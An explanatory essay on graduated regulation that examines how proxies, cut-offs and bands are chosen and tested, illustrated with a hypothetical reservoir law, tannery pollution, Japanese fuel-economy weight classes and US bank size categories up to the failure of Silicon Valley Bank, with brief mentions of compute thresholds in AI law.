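# Graduated Regulatory Bands and the Proxies Behind Them

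## Bands, cut-offs and proxies

Graduated regulation groups firms, sites or products by something officials can measure, and sets different duties for each group. Bank supervisors use a bank's total assets, chemical-safety inspectors use the tonnes of a substance on a site, and AI regulators have begun to use the amount of computation used to train a model. The measured quantity is a *proxy* for a risk that is hard to measure directly. The value at which the legal treatment changes is a *cut-off*, or threshold, and the range between two cut-offs is a *band*. Everyone in a band has the same duties or the same *relief* (an exemption, a lighter duty or a simpler procedure).

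Lawmakers in almost every field use cut-offs, and few people defend them as exact. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes two flaws. Cut-offs divide people sharply even though most risks vary continuously. Officials also have to pick a quantity they can measure, even where nobody can fully measure the risk behind it.

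### Why regulators measure something else

Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its size, usually by multiplying them. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983), a law-review article on how exact regulators should make their rules, applies this to airline pilots. A pilot should retire when the likelihood of the accidents he might cause, multiplied by their consequences, exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement.

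Suppose a country has several hundred private reservoirs, and its government wants inspectors to visit the dangerous ones. One reservoir is very large and well built. Its dam has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given year, and the flood would do $1 billion of damage. Another is a farm pond of 30,000 cubic metres behind an earth bank in poor condition, which has a one-in-100 chance of failing each year and would do $10 million of damage. Each carries an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but an official who knew only the volume of water would rank the large reservoir far above the pond.

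The main reason for not measuring the risk itself is cost. An engineer would have to drill into every dam, model the path of every flood and count the houses in it, while a surveyor can work out the volume in an afternoon.

Numerical cut-offs also provide certainty. Diver compares three ways of writing the pilot rule. The first bars anyone past a sixtieth birthday, which pilots, airlines and officials would all interpret the same way. The second bars anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident", which seems closer to the real aim, but different officials would apply it differently. The third uses a long set of tables combining experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. It might separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, but would be laborious to apply. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, which have their content before people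 act, from standards, which get theirs only afterwards. A numerical cut-off is a rule in this sense, so the owner of a planned reservoir can consult it before construction starts.

Regulators also need to act before the harm occurs, and some quantities can be measured much earlier than others. A reservoir's volume is known from the builder's drawings, long before filling it shows whether the dam is sound. Bommasani and colleagues note that an AI developer can similarly estimate training computation in advance, but can test a model only once it exists and learn its effect on the public only after release. They add that outsiders should be able to check the figure, and cite a New York policy on AI that let firms decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to "widespread null compliance".

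### Four designs

The simplest design is a single cut-off. For example, a government might require yearly inspections of every reservoir that holds 100,000 cubic metres or more, costing the owner $20,000 a year. An owner whose reservoir holds 99,999 cubic metres would pay nothing, but adding one cubic metre would cost them $20,000 a year.

Such a jump in total duties or costs is a *cliff*, which tax economists call a notch. Shaviro (2010), a tax scholar, illustrates it with a 10 per cent income tax that applies only to people who earn $100,000 or more. If the tax applied to all their income, someone earning $99,999.99 would owe $10,000 after earning one more cent. Exempting the first $100,000 would remove the cliff without changing the rate or the threshold, because the same person would owe nothing at $100,000 and 10 per cent of anything above it. Viswanathan, in *The Hidden Costs of Cliff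 Effects in Regulatory Regimes*, objects that cliffs can put two firms in nearly identical circumstances into very different financial positions, though he accepts that the clarity of the line may sometimes make up for this.

Using several bands replaces one large increase in cost with smaller ones. Suppose reservoirs under 50,000 cubic metres need no inspection, those from 50,000 up to 100,000 need a brief one costing $5,000 a year, those from 100,000 up to 200,000 need a fuller one costing $10,000, and larger ones need the full inspection at $20,000. Crossing a threshold now adds at most $10,000 a year, but adding water within a band still costs nothing extra. A forum post, *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, gives an extreme example from eighteenth-century England, where stealing goods worth 12 pence was a capital crime. A thief who already faced hanging could murder the witnesses without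 increasing the penalty, and juries were known to lie about the value of stolen goods to keep a defendant below the threshold.

A *sliding scale* has no steps, so small changes in the measured quantity bring small changes in treatment. Each owner pays ten cents a year for every cubic metre above 50,000, up to a maximum of $20,000, and inspectors spend their hours in proportion.

| Volume (cubic metres) | Single cut-off | Several bands | Sliding scale |
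|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 99,999 | $0 | $5,000 | $4,999.90 |
| 100,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 250,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The sliding scale also limits the harm when lawmakers put a line in the wrong place, which they often do because they have little information. Kolber (2021) makes this argument, mainly about criminal law, in *Line Drawing in the Dark*. On a smooth scale, a small mistake about the line produces a small mistake in the outcome, while in what he calls a "bumpy" law it can produce an enormous one. If the government sets its figures 10,000 cubic metres too low, no owner on the sliding scale overpays by more than $1,000 a year, but under the single cut-off everyone between 100,000 and 110,000 cubic metres gets a $20,000 bill that should have been zero.

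*Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) argues that sliding scales are often feasible in tax, where sharp lines remain widespread. Taxes are easy to scale because money divides into cents, while a ban or a licence is harder to divide. A scale also makes the exact volume of every reservoir matter, whereas under a single cut-off officials need to measure carefully only the reservoirs close to the line.

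The remaining design keeps the cut-off but allows exceptions to it. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, a reservoir of 100,000 cubic metres or more counts as dangerous unless its owner shows otherwise, for example with an engineer's report that a flood would cross only empty moor. A *designation power* lets the regulator put a reservoir below the cut-off, such as the rotten farm pond, in the strict band. The European Union's AI Act combines a computation cut-off with a designation power.

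Either device reintroduces the judgement that a numerical cut-off had made unnecessary. Diver is sceptical of softening a bright line with exceptions, because whoever exempts "especially robust" sixty-year-olds must then define "robust" and choose again between vague, inaccurate and laborious tests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that adopted an age-60 rule for pilots in 1959, had a statutory power to grant exemptions but, by Diver's account, had denied every petition without a hearing. A Presumption that nobody ever rebuts has the same effect as a single cut-off, but requires more paperwork.

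### Relief withdrawn and duties added

Parliament could word the reservoir law to require inspection of reservoirs of 100,000 cubic metres or more, or to require inspection of all reservoirs but exempt those below 100,000. Under either wording, the owner of a reservoir of 99,999 cubic metres pays nothing and the owner of one of 100,000 pays $20,000, so the incentive to stay one cubic metre short is the same.

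A subsidy that ends at the line works like an exemption. If the government inspected nobody and instead paid $20,000 a year to every owner below the line, small owners would be richer than under the inspection law, and more people might build small reservoirs. But crossing the line would still cost an owner $20,000 a year. If owners lost the subsidy and became subject to inspection at the same volume, crossing would cost $40,000 a year. The height of a cliff is therefore the total cost of all the duties and lost relief that share the cut-off, whatever statutes they come from. Owners respond to that total, and where it is large they may crowd just below the line, a pattern economists call *bunching*.

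Bommasani and colleagues treat exemption and heightened scrutiny as two uses of the same tool. Their example of an exemption is the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with revenue under $500,000 a year from its record-keeping duties. Whether a rule is worded as an exemption or as heightened scrutiny can still determine, for example, who has to prove a reservoir's volume and what happens if nobody has measured it.

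### What a proxy can stand for

Kolber imagines a hundred women lined up by height and someone who must mark where "tall" begins. The task has no right answer unless the mark has a purpose, such as identifying who can reach a top shelf or who is tall enough for professional basketball. The same is true of regulatory cut-offs, which serve at least three purposes.

Some proxies track the size of the possible harm. The volume of a reservoir is one, since it limits how much water can come down the valley. The number of users of an online platform is another, since a failure on a larger platform can reach more people. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts platforms under greater scrutiny once they have 45 million monthly active users in the EU.

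Other proxies track likelihood. A regulator can use a pilot's age to help estimate the chance of sudden incapacity, but not the number of passengers on board. A dam's age would similarly help estimate the chance of failure.

Other proxies have little to do with danger and instead track whether a firm can afford to comply. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most ten employees from keeping certain logs of injuries and illnesses, which Bommasani and colleagues mention as an example of sparing small firms that may lack the staff to comply. Labonte and Perkins (2021) explain the reasoning in *Over the Line*, a report for the US Congress, with the example of a 20-employee bank that has to hire one more accountant because of a new regulation. That is a heavy burden for the small bank but a trivial one for a large bank with departments of accountants. Even if both banks pose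 the same danger per dollar of business, the regulation's costs can exceed its benefits at the small bank but not at the large one.

Problems arise when one cut-off has to serve several of these purposes. Bank asset cut-offs, for instance, are meant both to contain the danger of a large failure and to spare small banks expense. In the reservoir country, the owner of the rotten pond may be the person who cannot afford $20,000 a year, so no volume cut-off can both protect the people below his pond and spare him a bill that may bankrupt him. The government could separate the two aims by inspecting the pond at its own expense. Bommasani and colleagues recommend, as a starting point, that policymakers choose the quantity to match the aim: head count or revenue to shelter start-ups, test results to catch dangerous abilities, and measures of use to address large-scale disruption.

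### Missed cases and false alarms

A *missed case* is a dangerous subject in a light band, and a *false alarm* is a harmless one in a strict band. Lawyers usually call a rule that produces missed cases under-inclusive and one that produces false alarms over-inclusive. Most cut-offs produce some of each. The single cut-off at 100,000 cubic metres leaves out the rotten pond and costs the owner of a sound reservoir on an empty moor $20,000 a year. Diver judges that the birthday rule grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let others fly who should stop.

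Moving the cut-off mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. At 30,000 cubic metres, the law would cover the rotten pond, but also every sound pond of the same size. How far to move it depends on what each error costs. If inspection removed all the danger, inspecting a pond with an expected loss of $100,000 a year would save $80,000 after the inspector's $20,000 bill, enough to pay for four unnecessary inspections elsewhere. To reduce both errors at once, the government needs better information, such as the age of the dam or the number of houses below it, but it was trying to avoid paying for that information.

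A crude proxy can also be the best one available. Congress ordered a study of the age-60 rule, and in 1981 the expert panel reported no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other specific age. It still recommended keeping the rule, because none of the medical and simulator tests it examined predicted loss of function well enough to replace age. Vague standards also lead to errors, since an official who must judge "unreasonable risk" case by case will misjudge some cases. A fair comparison between a numerical cut-off and a vague standard counts the errors made under each.

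### How much of the risk, and for how long

How well any such rule works depends on how much of the risk the measured quantity captures, and for how long. A quantity that tracks the risk well at first can track it less well later, even though the number in the statute stays the same. If a builder puts up forty houses below a harmless pond, for example, the risk rises but the pond's volume does not change.

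Inflation steadily lowers the real value of a cut-off set in money. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, a case against fixed lines from a think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that this figure has not changed since 1972, though inflation alone would have raised it past $75,000. Banks therefore file more and more reports that are false alarms, which can make the important ones harder to find. A fixed cut-off on AI computation may instead miss models it would once have caught, as developers learn to get more from each unit of computation.

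The link between proxy and risk can also change, and adjusting for inflation does not fix that. When the FAA chose age 60, airlines were introducing turbojets on a large scale, and even experienced pilots needed extensive retraining to fly them, so replacing an older pilot seemed to cost little. By 1983, Diver writes, no such transition was under way, training a replacement cost an estimated $250,000, and between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots were turning 60 each year. Medical testing had improved, but doctors had also learned more about how much a pilot's performance depends on mental functions they still could not test. Diver narrowly favored keeping the rule and welcomed the FAA's decision to reopen the matter. Bommasani and colleagues want AI laws to address both problems by including a way to change the threshold and a way to replace the proxy.

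## How cut-offs are chosen and how their fit to a risk is tested

After choosing a proxy, a regulator must decide where to set the cut-off. The simplest rule is to exempt a firm when compliance would cost it more than the harm prevented. This usually favours small firms, because fixed costs burden them more heavily and they have less harm to prevent. In *Does Size Matter*, an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, Bradford notes that the benefits of regulation generally grow in proportion to a firm's size.

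### Weighing compliance costs against harm

Suppose tanneries line a country's rivers, and each tonne of leather they make does $50 of damage to the water. Filters would reduce the damage to $20 a tonne, but cost every tannery $20,000 a year plus $10 for each tonne it makes. A tannery making 500 tonnes would spend $25,000 to prevent $15,000 of damage, while one making 2,000 tonnes would spend $40,000 to prevent $60,000. The two sides balance at 1,000 tonnes. In general,

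break-even size = K ÷ (H − h − k)

where K is the fixed cost of complying, k is the extra cost per unit of output, H is the harm per unit without regulation and h is the harm per unit with it. If k is larger than the reduction in harm, regulation fails the comparison at every size.

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) presents an early formal model of this trade-off. Economists use "tiering" to mean imposing lighter requirements on smaller firms. In the model, the regulator taxes harmful activity, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. Firms differ in how much they have of a scarce resource, such as managerial ability. For a small enough firm, collecting the tax may cost more than it achieves.

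Brock and Evans assume that the government can observe each firm's type. Such a regulator could impose full duties on a capable firm even if it chose to produce little. Most regulators see only output, revenue or head count, all of which a firm can change. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) therefore models a regulator who can observe a firm's output but not its efficiency. In this model, the most efficient firms produce more than the cut-off and comply. Firms of middling efficiency hold their output exactly at the cut-off, and the least efficient stay below it, producing the same amount as they would without regulation.

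In this model, the simple comparison of costs and harm can give the wrong answer, partly because it leaves out firms that would close. Suppose a tannery earns a profit of $5,000 a year and causes $10,000 of damage. Filters would cost it $22,000 and prevent $6,000 of the damage, so by the simple comparison it should be exempt. But if the law required filters, the owner would close the tannery instead of buying them. The country would lose the $5,000 of profit and avoid all $10,000 of damage, so the exemption leaves it $5,000 a year worse off. This would still be true if filters cost ten times as much, because the owner would never buy them. Kaplow finds that it can be best to exempt no firms, however high compliance costs are.

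Firms that shrink to qualify complicate the answer further. Suppose the cut-off is 1,000 tonnes, and a tannery owner would be equally well off making 1,200 tonnes with filters or 1,000 without. If he shrinks, the compliance costs he saves match the earnings he gives up, so the only change for society is that damage rises from $24,000 (1,200 tonnes at $20) to $50,000 (1,000 tonnes at $50). But if a tannery shrank from 3,000 tonnes to 1,000, damage would fall from $60,000 to $50,000. Whether shrinking is good or bad therefore depends on how much output disappears and how much dirtier the remaining output becomes.

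Kaplow combines these effects in a condition for the best cut-off. In simplified notation, the gain from raising a cut-off E by one unit is

n × (h × Q − H × E) + the sum, over firms already sitting at the cut-off, of (price − marginal cost − H)

where n is the number of firms that newly shrink and Q is what each of them would have produced under regulation. The first part is the change in harm from those firms. The second covers firms that were already holding back and now produce one more unit each, which earns them some profit but does H of harm. The best cut-off, if it lies somewhere in the middle of the range, is where the total is zero.

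Neither K nor k appears in this condition, because the marginal firm's savings in compliance costs and its lost earnings cancel. Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they determine which firms are on the margin. When filters are expensive, larger tanneries find it worthwhile to shrink, and each removes more regulated output by doing so, which favours a higher cut-off. But there may be fewer tanneries of that size, and the group at the cut-off changes too. Kaplow shows that the overall effect can go either way, so an industry's high compliance costs do not by themselves show that the exemption should be larger.

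He also cites evidence that exempt firms can cause much of the harm. In 2015, China decided to shut down small businesses that produced far more than their share of its water pollution. In the United States, Becker and Henderson found that production had shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this shift contributed to worse air.

If the government could tax both compliant and non-compliant output at the full value of the harm each causes, it would not need to force any firm to comply. A tannery would pay $50 a tonne without filters and $20 with them, and its owner would buy filters exactly when they were worth buying. Kaplow proves this for his model, but notes that governments do not generally use such taxes. Setting the taxes would also require the regulator to know the harm per tonne, and regulators usually use a proxy to avoid measuring that.

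### Measuring fit with R-squared

In Kaplow's model, every unregulated tonne does the same harm, so a regulator who knows whether a firm complies can calculate its damage exactly from its output. Real proxies are less accurate. In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (2018 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues worked out how to measure the resulting loss.

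The paper models a government that wants to tax each product at exactly the harm it causes, but can set the tax only by a proxy, such as a car's official fuel consumption. It therefore taxes some products too much and others too little. Each error changes how much people buy, and under the paper's assumptions the change is proportional to the error. The resulting loss is half the error multiplied by the change in quantity, so it grows with the square of the error. A $20 error in the tax causes four times the loss of a $10 error.

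Ordinary least-squares regression draws the line that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. If an analyst plots each product's harm against the proxy and fits such a line, the line is therefore also the best available tax on the proxy. The R-squared of the regression, a standard measure of how much of the variation in one quantity another explains, then has a direct meaning:

R² = (loss under a flat tax − loss under the proxy tax) ÷ (loss under a flat tax − loss under the ideal tax)

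= 1 − Σ(harm − proxy tax)² ÷ Σ(harm − average harm)²

A flat tax charges every product for the average harm, and a perfectly targeted tax has no loss. If the R-squared is 0.6, the best tax on the proxy achieves 60 per cent of the improvement that the perfectly targeted tax would achieve over the flat one.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The harm from each unit of a product stays the same whatever the tax.
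- Demand and supply respond in straight lines over the relevant range.
- Errors in the tax are unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to a product's price.
- Products that are close substitutes do not tend to have similar errors, or opposite ones.

The model also assumes competitive markets and only one market failure to correct. R-squared understates how useful the proxy is if substitutes have similar errors, contrary to another of the model's assumptions, and overstates it if they have similar values of the proxy. Random mistakes in measuring the harm make R-squared too low, but an analyst who knows roughly how large they are can correct for them.

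Jacobsen and colleagues applied the method to American cars. Fuel-economy rules treat two models with the same official rating identically, even if one lasts for many more miles and so burns much more petrol over its life. The researchers used records from California's smog checks to estimate the average lifetime mileage of each model, then regressed lifetime carbon dioxide emissions on the official rating. The R-squared was 0.29, so even a well-designed tax on the rating would achieve less than a third of what a tax on both rating and longevity could. This is a poor fit, given that the rating is one of the factors used to calculate lifetime emissions. An analyst could run the same regression on AI models with training compute as the proxy, but there is no agreed measure of danger to use in place of emissions.

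Dividing a proxy into bands loses more information, because everyone within a band gets the same treatment. Suppose a proxy predicts harm along a straight line and its values are spread evenly. With N equal bands, the share of the proxy's explanatory power lost is 1/N², so two bands keep 75 per cent and four keep about 94 per cent. The position of the cut-off also matters. A single cut-off that puts only the top tenth in a strict band keeps 27 per cent. Bands do better when harm jumps at some value of the proxy, or when nearly all the harm is concentrated at the top of the proxy's range.

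The cost of generating electricity, for example, changes from hour to hour, but most customers pay a constant price. Jacobsen and colleagues took the wholesale price for all 8,784 hours of 2012 in PJM, a large electricity market in the eastern United States, and tested how closely simpler pricing schemes would follow it. A separate price for each hour of the day had an R-squared of 0.135. Merging the 24 hours into two bands, with a peak from 2 to 6 p.m., reduced it to 0.040, a loss of about 70 per cent. Even a scheme with a different price for every combination of hour, weekday and month reached only 0.428.

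### Counting the errors

R-squared works well as a measure of fit for taxes, which can take any value. An inspection law either covers a site or doesn't, and there may be only a few dangerous sites. In that case, officials can learn more by counting the dangerous sites the law misses and the safe ones it covers.

Suppose engineers drill into the dams at 100 reservoir sites and find that ten are dangerous. A cut-off on reservoir volume would put 20 sites in the strict band, including seven of the dangerous ones.

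| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict band | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Light band | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The *hit rate* is the share of dangerous sites that the cut-off catches, here 7 out of 10 (70 per cent). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless sites that it catches, here 13 out of 90 (about 14 per cent). *Precision* is the share of caught sites that are dangerous, here 7 out of 20 (35 per cent). Picking 20 sites at random would catch about two dangerous ones. Volume is therefore a useful proxy here, even though most of the inspections are unnecessary.

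The share of sites that the law classifies correctly is less useful. It is 84 per cent here, but a law that required no inspections would score 90 per cent, because 90 of the 100 sites are harmless.

Now suppose the government moves the cut-off. A higher cut-off would cover eight sites, four of them dangerous, and a lower one would cover 40, nine of them dangerous. As before, inspecting a site costs $20,000 a year and, if the site is dangerous, prevents an expected loss of $100,000.

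| Sites covered | Dangerous sites caught | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 40% | 4% | 50% | $240,000 |
| 20 | 7 | 70% | 14% | 35% | $300,000 |
| 40 | 9 | 90% | 34% | 22.5% | $100,000 |

Lowering the cut-off to cover 40 sites instead of 20 catches two more dangerous sites and costs another $400,000, or $200,000 for each dangerous site caught. That is too much if each would otherwise cause an expected loss of $100,000, but well worth it if the loss is $1 million. At $1 million, covering 40 sites is the best option in the table, slightly better than inspecting all 100.

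Precision also depends heavily on how rare the danger is. If only ten of 1,000 sites were dangerous, a cut-off with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would catch seven dangerous sites and 143 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 35 per cent to under 5 per cent, though the proxy would be just as good at telling the two kinds of site apart. Rules against rare disasters often have this problem.

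To fill in such a table, someone has to find out which sites below the cut-off are dangerous. Inspectors who visit only the strict band can count false alarms but not missed cases, and may conclude that the cut-off is too low when it is too high. Checking a random sample of sites in the light band would avoid this.

### Measuring how firms respond

A table of errors describes sites on a single day, but owners may later move to the favourable side of the cut-off. Economists measure this movement by looking for bunching. They divide the proxy into narrow bins and count the firms or products in each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, excluding the bins near the cut-off, to estimate what the distribution would have been without the rule. The excess above the curve at the cut-off is the estimated number that moved, and the shortfall below it on the unfavourable side helps show how far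 they moved.

*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) reports that French firms face substantially more regulation once they have 50 employees. Many firms have exactly 49, a pattern visible without any statistics.

One of the most detailed studies, Ito and Sallee's *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2014), examines the weight of Japanese cars. Japan sets a fuel-economy target for each weight class, and the target falls in steps as cars get heavier. A manufacturer's cars have to meet their targets on average, weighted by sales. A manufacturer can therefore gain by adding a few kilograms to a car just below a step, which gives it an easier target. Ito and Sallee used government data on all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, covering about 1,200 to 1,700 configurations a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram bins,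 the finest the data allowed, and marked the bins at each step separately when estimating how weights would be distributed without bunching at the steps.

The bins at the steps contained more than twice as many cars as those around them. That alone could have had another cause, such as a preference for certain standard weights. But when the government introduced a new schedule in 2009, with most weight classes 120 kilograms wide instead of 250, the peaks moved to the new steps. It is hard to see what else but the regulation could have caused that.

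Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made 10 per cent of Japanese car models heavier in response to the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms, or about a tenth of the car's weight. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the response worked against the purpose of the policy. They are also more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the losses from this added danger at $1 billion a year. The 10 per cent is a share of models, not sales, so the share of cars on the road may differ.

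Regulators set targets by weight because heavy cars have more difficulty meeting a high standard. The same standard for every car would have required some very expensive improvements while leaving cheap ones undone. In the 2015 version of the study, Ito and Sallee simulated the alternatives and found that the added weight accounted for 30 per cent of the regulation's total cost. In their simulations, varying the standard by weight still did better than a single standard without trading, because it partly evened out the cost of improvements. A single standard that let manufacturers trade credits did better than both, since it evened out costs without rewarding weight.

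Researchers can also estimate the cost of a rule from the bunching of firms just below its cut-off. A firm that stays small to avoid a duty gives up some growth. If the firm is indifferent between growing and staying small, the value of that growth roughly equals the cost of the duty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) describes such estimates for US companies, whose duties depend on their public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold. At the $75 million line, where the audit and control requirements of section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act begin, the estimated cost was $122,000 a year. At a $25 million line for fuller disclosure, it was $26,000. These estimates apply to the indifferent firm, and other firms may face higher or lower costs.

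Bunching does not necessarily mean that a rule has failed. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* reports that firms cluster near the emissions threshold of California's carbon market. Because that threshold measures the harm itself, a firm that cuts its emissions to stay below it has reduced some of the harm, although the paper also estimates that removing the exemption would raise productivity by 0.2 per cent. By contrast, a Japanese car that gains 110 kilograms does more harm than before, and a bank that shrinks its balance sheet for a few days around the reporting date may change its risk very little.

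A smooth distribution does not prove that nobody responded. Some firms may have closed, or adjusted too imprecisely to form a peak. The method also needs a large sample. It can work with thousands of cars or banks, but with only 40 firms an analyst could hardly tell bunching from chance.

### Drift and Goodhart's law

Inflation lowers the real value of a cut-off set in money, so the cut-off captures more cases. This is like moving from the row with 20 sites to the row with 40 in the reservoir table, which more than doubles the false alarms. Technical progress can have the opposite effect, like moving to the row with eight sites, which misses three more dangerous sites.

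American fuel-economy tests show how to tell whether a cut-off is set at the wrong level or the proxy itself is poor. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designed its original test in 1978, with low highway speeds and no air conditioning, and the ratings became less accurate as cars and driving habits changed. In 2008 the EPA changed the test used for the ratings shown to car buyers, but for political reasons regulators kept using the 1978 version to judge manufacturers' compliance. Jacobsen and colleagues compared ratings from the two tests for a few hundred vehicles. The old ratings were too generous on average, and the average difference in estimated lifetime fuel costs was $1,700. But the R-squared between the old and new ratings was above 0.97, so most of the error was a shift that affected all cars in a similar way, which a regulator could fix by adjusting the standard. If the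 R-squared had been 0.5, adjusting the standard would not have been enough, and the regulator would have needed a different test.

People's responses to a cut-off can also weaken the link between a proxy and the risk. This is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. Suppose that after the reservoir law takes effect, the owners of four of the seven dangerous reservoirs in the strict band drain a little water to get below the cut-off. They have more reason to do so than the owners of sound dams, because an inspection would force them to pay for repairs. The strict band now contains 16 sites, three of them dangerous. The hit rate has fallen from 70 to 30 per cent and precision from 35 to 19 per cent, although neither the condition of the dams nor the law has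 changed.

An R-squared calculated before a rule takes effect cannot account for manufacturers redesigning products to suit the rule. Jacobsen and colleagues leave out such redesign because they assume that each product's harm is fixed and do not model the entry of new products. Ito and Sallee raise the same problem with the way the United States and Japan set their fuel-economy targets. Both countries fitted a line through existing cars, using size in the United States and weight in Japan. In a simple version of their model, that method is best only if manufacturers cannot change a car's size or weight in response.

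Ito and Sallee show that this causes larger losses when the proxy responds more strongly to incentives. A regulator may therefore do better with a proxy that fits the risk somewhat less well at first but is expensive to alter, such as the height of a dam instead of the volume of water behind it on inspection day. Regulators can check whether the choice still works by repeating the error count with data from after the rule took effect, especially for sites just below the line.

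## Bank size bands and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

American bank regulators sort banks mainly by total assets, which are mostly the loans a bank has made and the bonds it owns. At the end of 2020 the median bank had about $300 million in assets and the largest had over $3 trillion. Labonte and Perkins list more than a dozen asset cut-offs. The lowest is $48 million, where banks must start reporting on their mortgage applicants, and the highest is $700 billion.

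A bank can fail because its losses use up its capital, which is the owners' money, or because its depositors ask for cash faster than the bank can raise it. The rules for large banks address both dangers and become stricter in steps as a bank's assets grow.

### From Dodd-Frank to the four categories

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The act required banks with more than $10 billion of assets to run stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would lose in a severe downturn. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, also capped the fees these banks receive when customers pay by debit card. A new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, became their main supervisor for consumer law.

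Banks with at least $50 billion of assets had many more duties. The Fed ran its own stress tests on them, and they had to follow stricter rules on capital, liquidity and risk management. They also had to write a "living will", a plan for winding the bank down safely if it failed. Further capital and liquidity rules applied to banks with at least $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure.

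In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the main threshold for enhanced rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Banks between $50 billion and $100 billion kept little more than a duty to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. For banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, the law presumed that the enhanced rules were unnecessary, but the Fed could rebut that presumption and apply most of them if doing so would promote financial stability or the bank's own safety.

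The Fed then wrote a rule in 2019 that sorted every bank with more than $100 billion in assets into one of four categories. The category still depends mainly on total assets, but four other indicators can move a bank into a stricter one: cross-border activity, assets held outside the bank itself, off-balance-sheet commitments such as undrawn credit lines, and short-term wholesale funding, which is short-term borrowing largely from financial institutions.

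Two ratios account for much of the difference between the categories. The *liquidity coverage ratio* (LCR) compares the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds with the cash it would lose in a bad month:

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ expected net cash outflow over 30 days of stress

A bank under the full requirement needs a ratio of at least 100 per cent. The *net stable funding ratio* (NSFR) similarly tests whether a bank has enough long-lasting funding for the coming year.

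| Category | Which banks | Stress tests of capital | Liquidity duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | US banks with a high enough score for global importance | By the Fed every year; by the bank every year | Full LCR and NSFR; daily reports; monthly internal test |
| II | $700 billion of assets, or $100 billion with $75 billion of cross-border activity | By the Fed every year; by the bank every year | Full LCR and NSFR; daily reports; monthly internal test |
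| III | $250 billion of assets, or $100 billion with $75 billion in any of the other three indicators | By the Fed every year; by the bank every two years | Reduced LCR and NSFR, or full ones if wholesale funding reaches $75 billion; monthly internal test |
| IV | Other banks with $100 billion of assets | By the Fed every two years; none by the bank | No LCR or NSFR, or reduced ones if wholesale funding reaches $50 billion; monthly reports; quarterly internal test |

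The extra indicators rarely decide a US bank's category. In 2020 the only American bank in Category II was Northern Trust, which had about $150 billion of assets and qualified through its business abroad.

A bank with $249 billion of assets, little wholesale funding and no large foreign business is in Category IV. If it grows by less than 1 per cent, to $251 billion, it moves to Category III. The Fed then tests its capital every year instead of every other year, and the bank must start running its own test every two years. Its internal liquidity test becomes monthly. It must meet the reduced LCR and NSFR for the first time, write a living will every three years, and limit its exposure to any single counterparty. It also faces a leverage requirement that counts off-balance-sheet commitments, and the Fed can order it to hold more capital when risks in the financial system are high.

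When a bond falls in price, its owner has a paper loss that becomes real only if the owner sells. Banks in Categories I and II must include such losses when they calculate their capital, but banks in Categories III and IV may leave them out, so this duty does not start at $250 billion.

The Fed assigns banks to size bands using their average assets over four quarters, so a one-day jump in assets does not move a bank into a higher band. The higher band's requirements also take effect only after a transition period. Both features help banks that are growing slowly, but they give supervisors less time to oversee a fast-growing bank under the stricter requirements.

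### Silicon Valley Bank in Category IV

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was a California bank that served technology companies. Its four-quarter average assets passed $100 billion in 2021, which put its parent company in Category IV. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023, and seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of SVB.

By then few of the duties had taken effect. SVB owed its first capital plan in April 2022, and the liquidity rules for its category applied from the third quarter of that year. The Federal Reserve would not have stress-tested it until 2024. The Fed calculated that under the earlier law, which had a $50 billion threshold, SVB would have owed a capital plan in April 2019 and faced its first Fed stress test in 2020. SVB had run its own yearly stress tests from 2014 to 2018, but could stop once the new law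 passed.

The other indicators also kept SVB's requirements light. Its foreign exposure had been above $10 billion since the second quarter of 2020, which would have triggered the strictest rules under the old test, but the 2019 rule had replaced that test with a threshold of $75 billion in cross-border activity. Its wholesale funding passed the $50 billion threshold only in December 2022, and SVB would have had until the fourth quarter of 2023 to meet the reduced ratios. It also had few assets outside the bank, which held more than 98 per cent of the group's total.

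None of these indicators directly measured the two weaknesses that made SVB fragile. One was its reliance on uninsured deposits. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and customers with more than that have good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. A background report for the California State Assembly (2023) put uninsured money at 88 per cent of SVB's deposits at the end of 2022.

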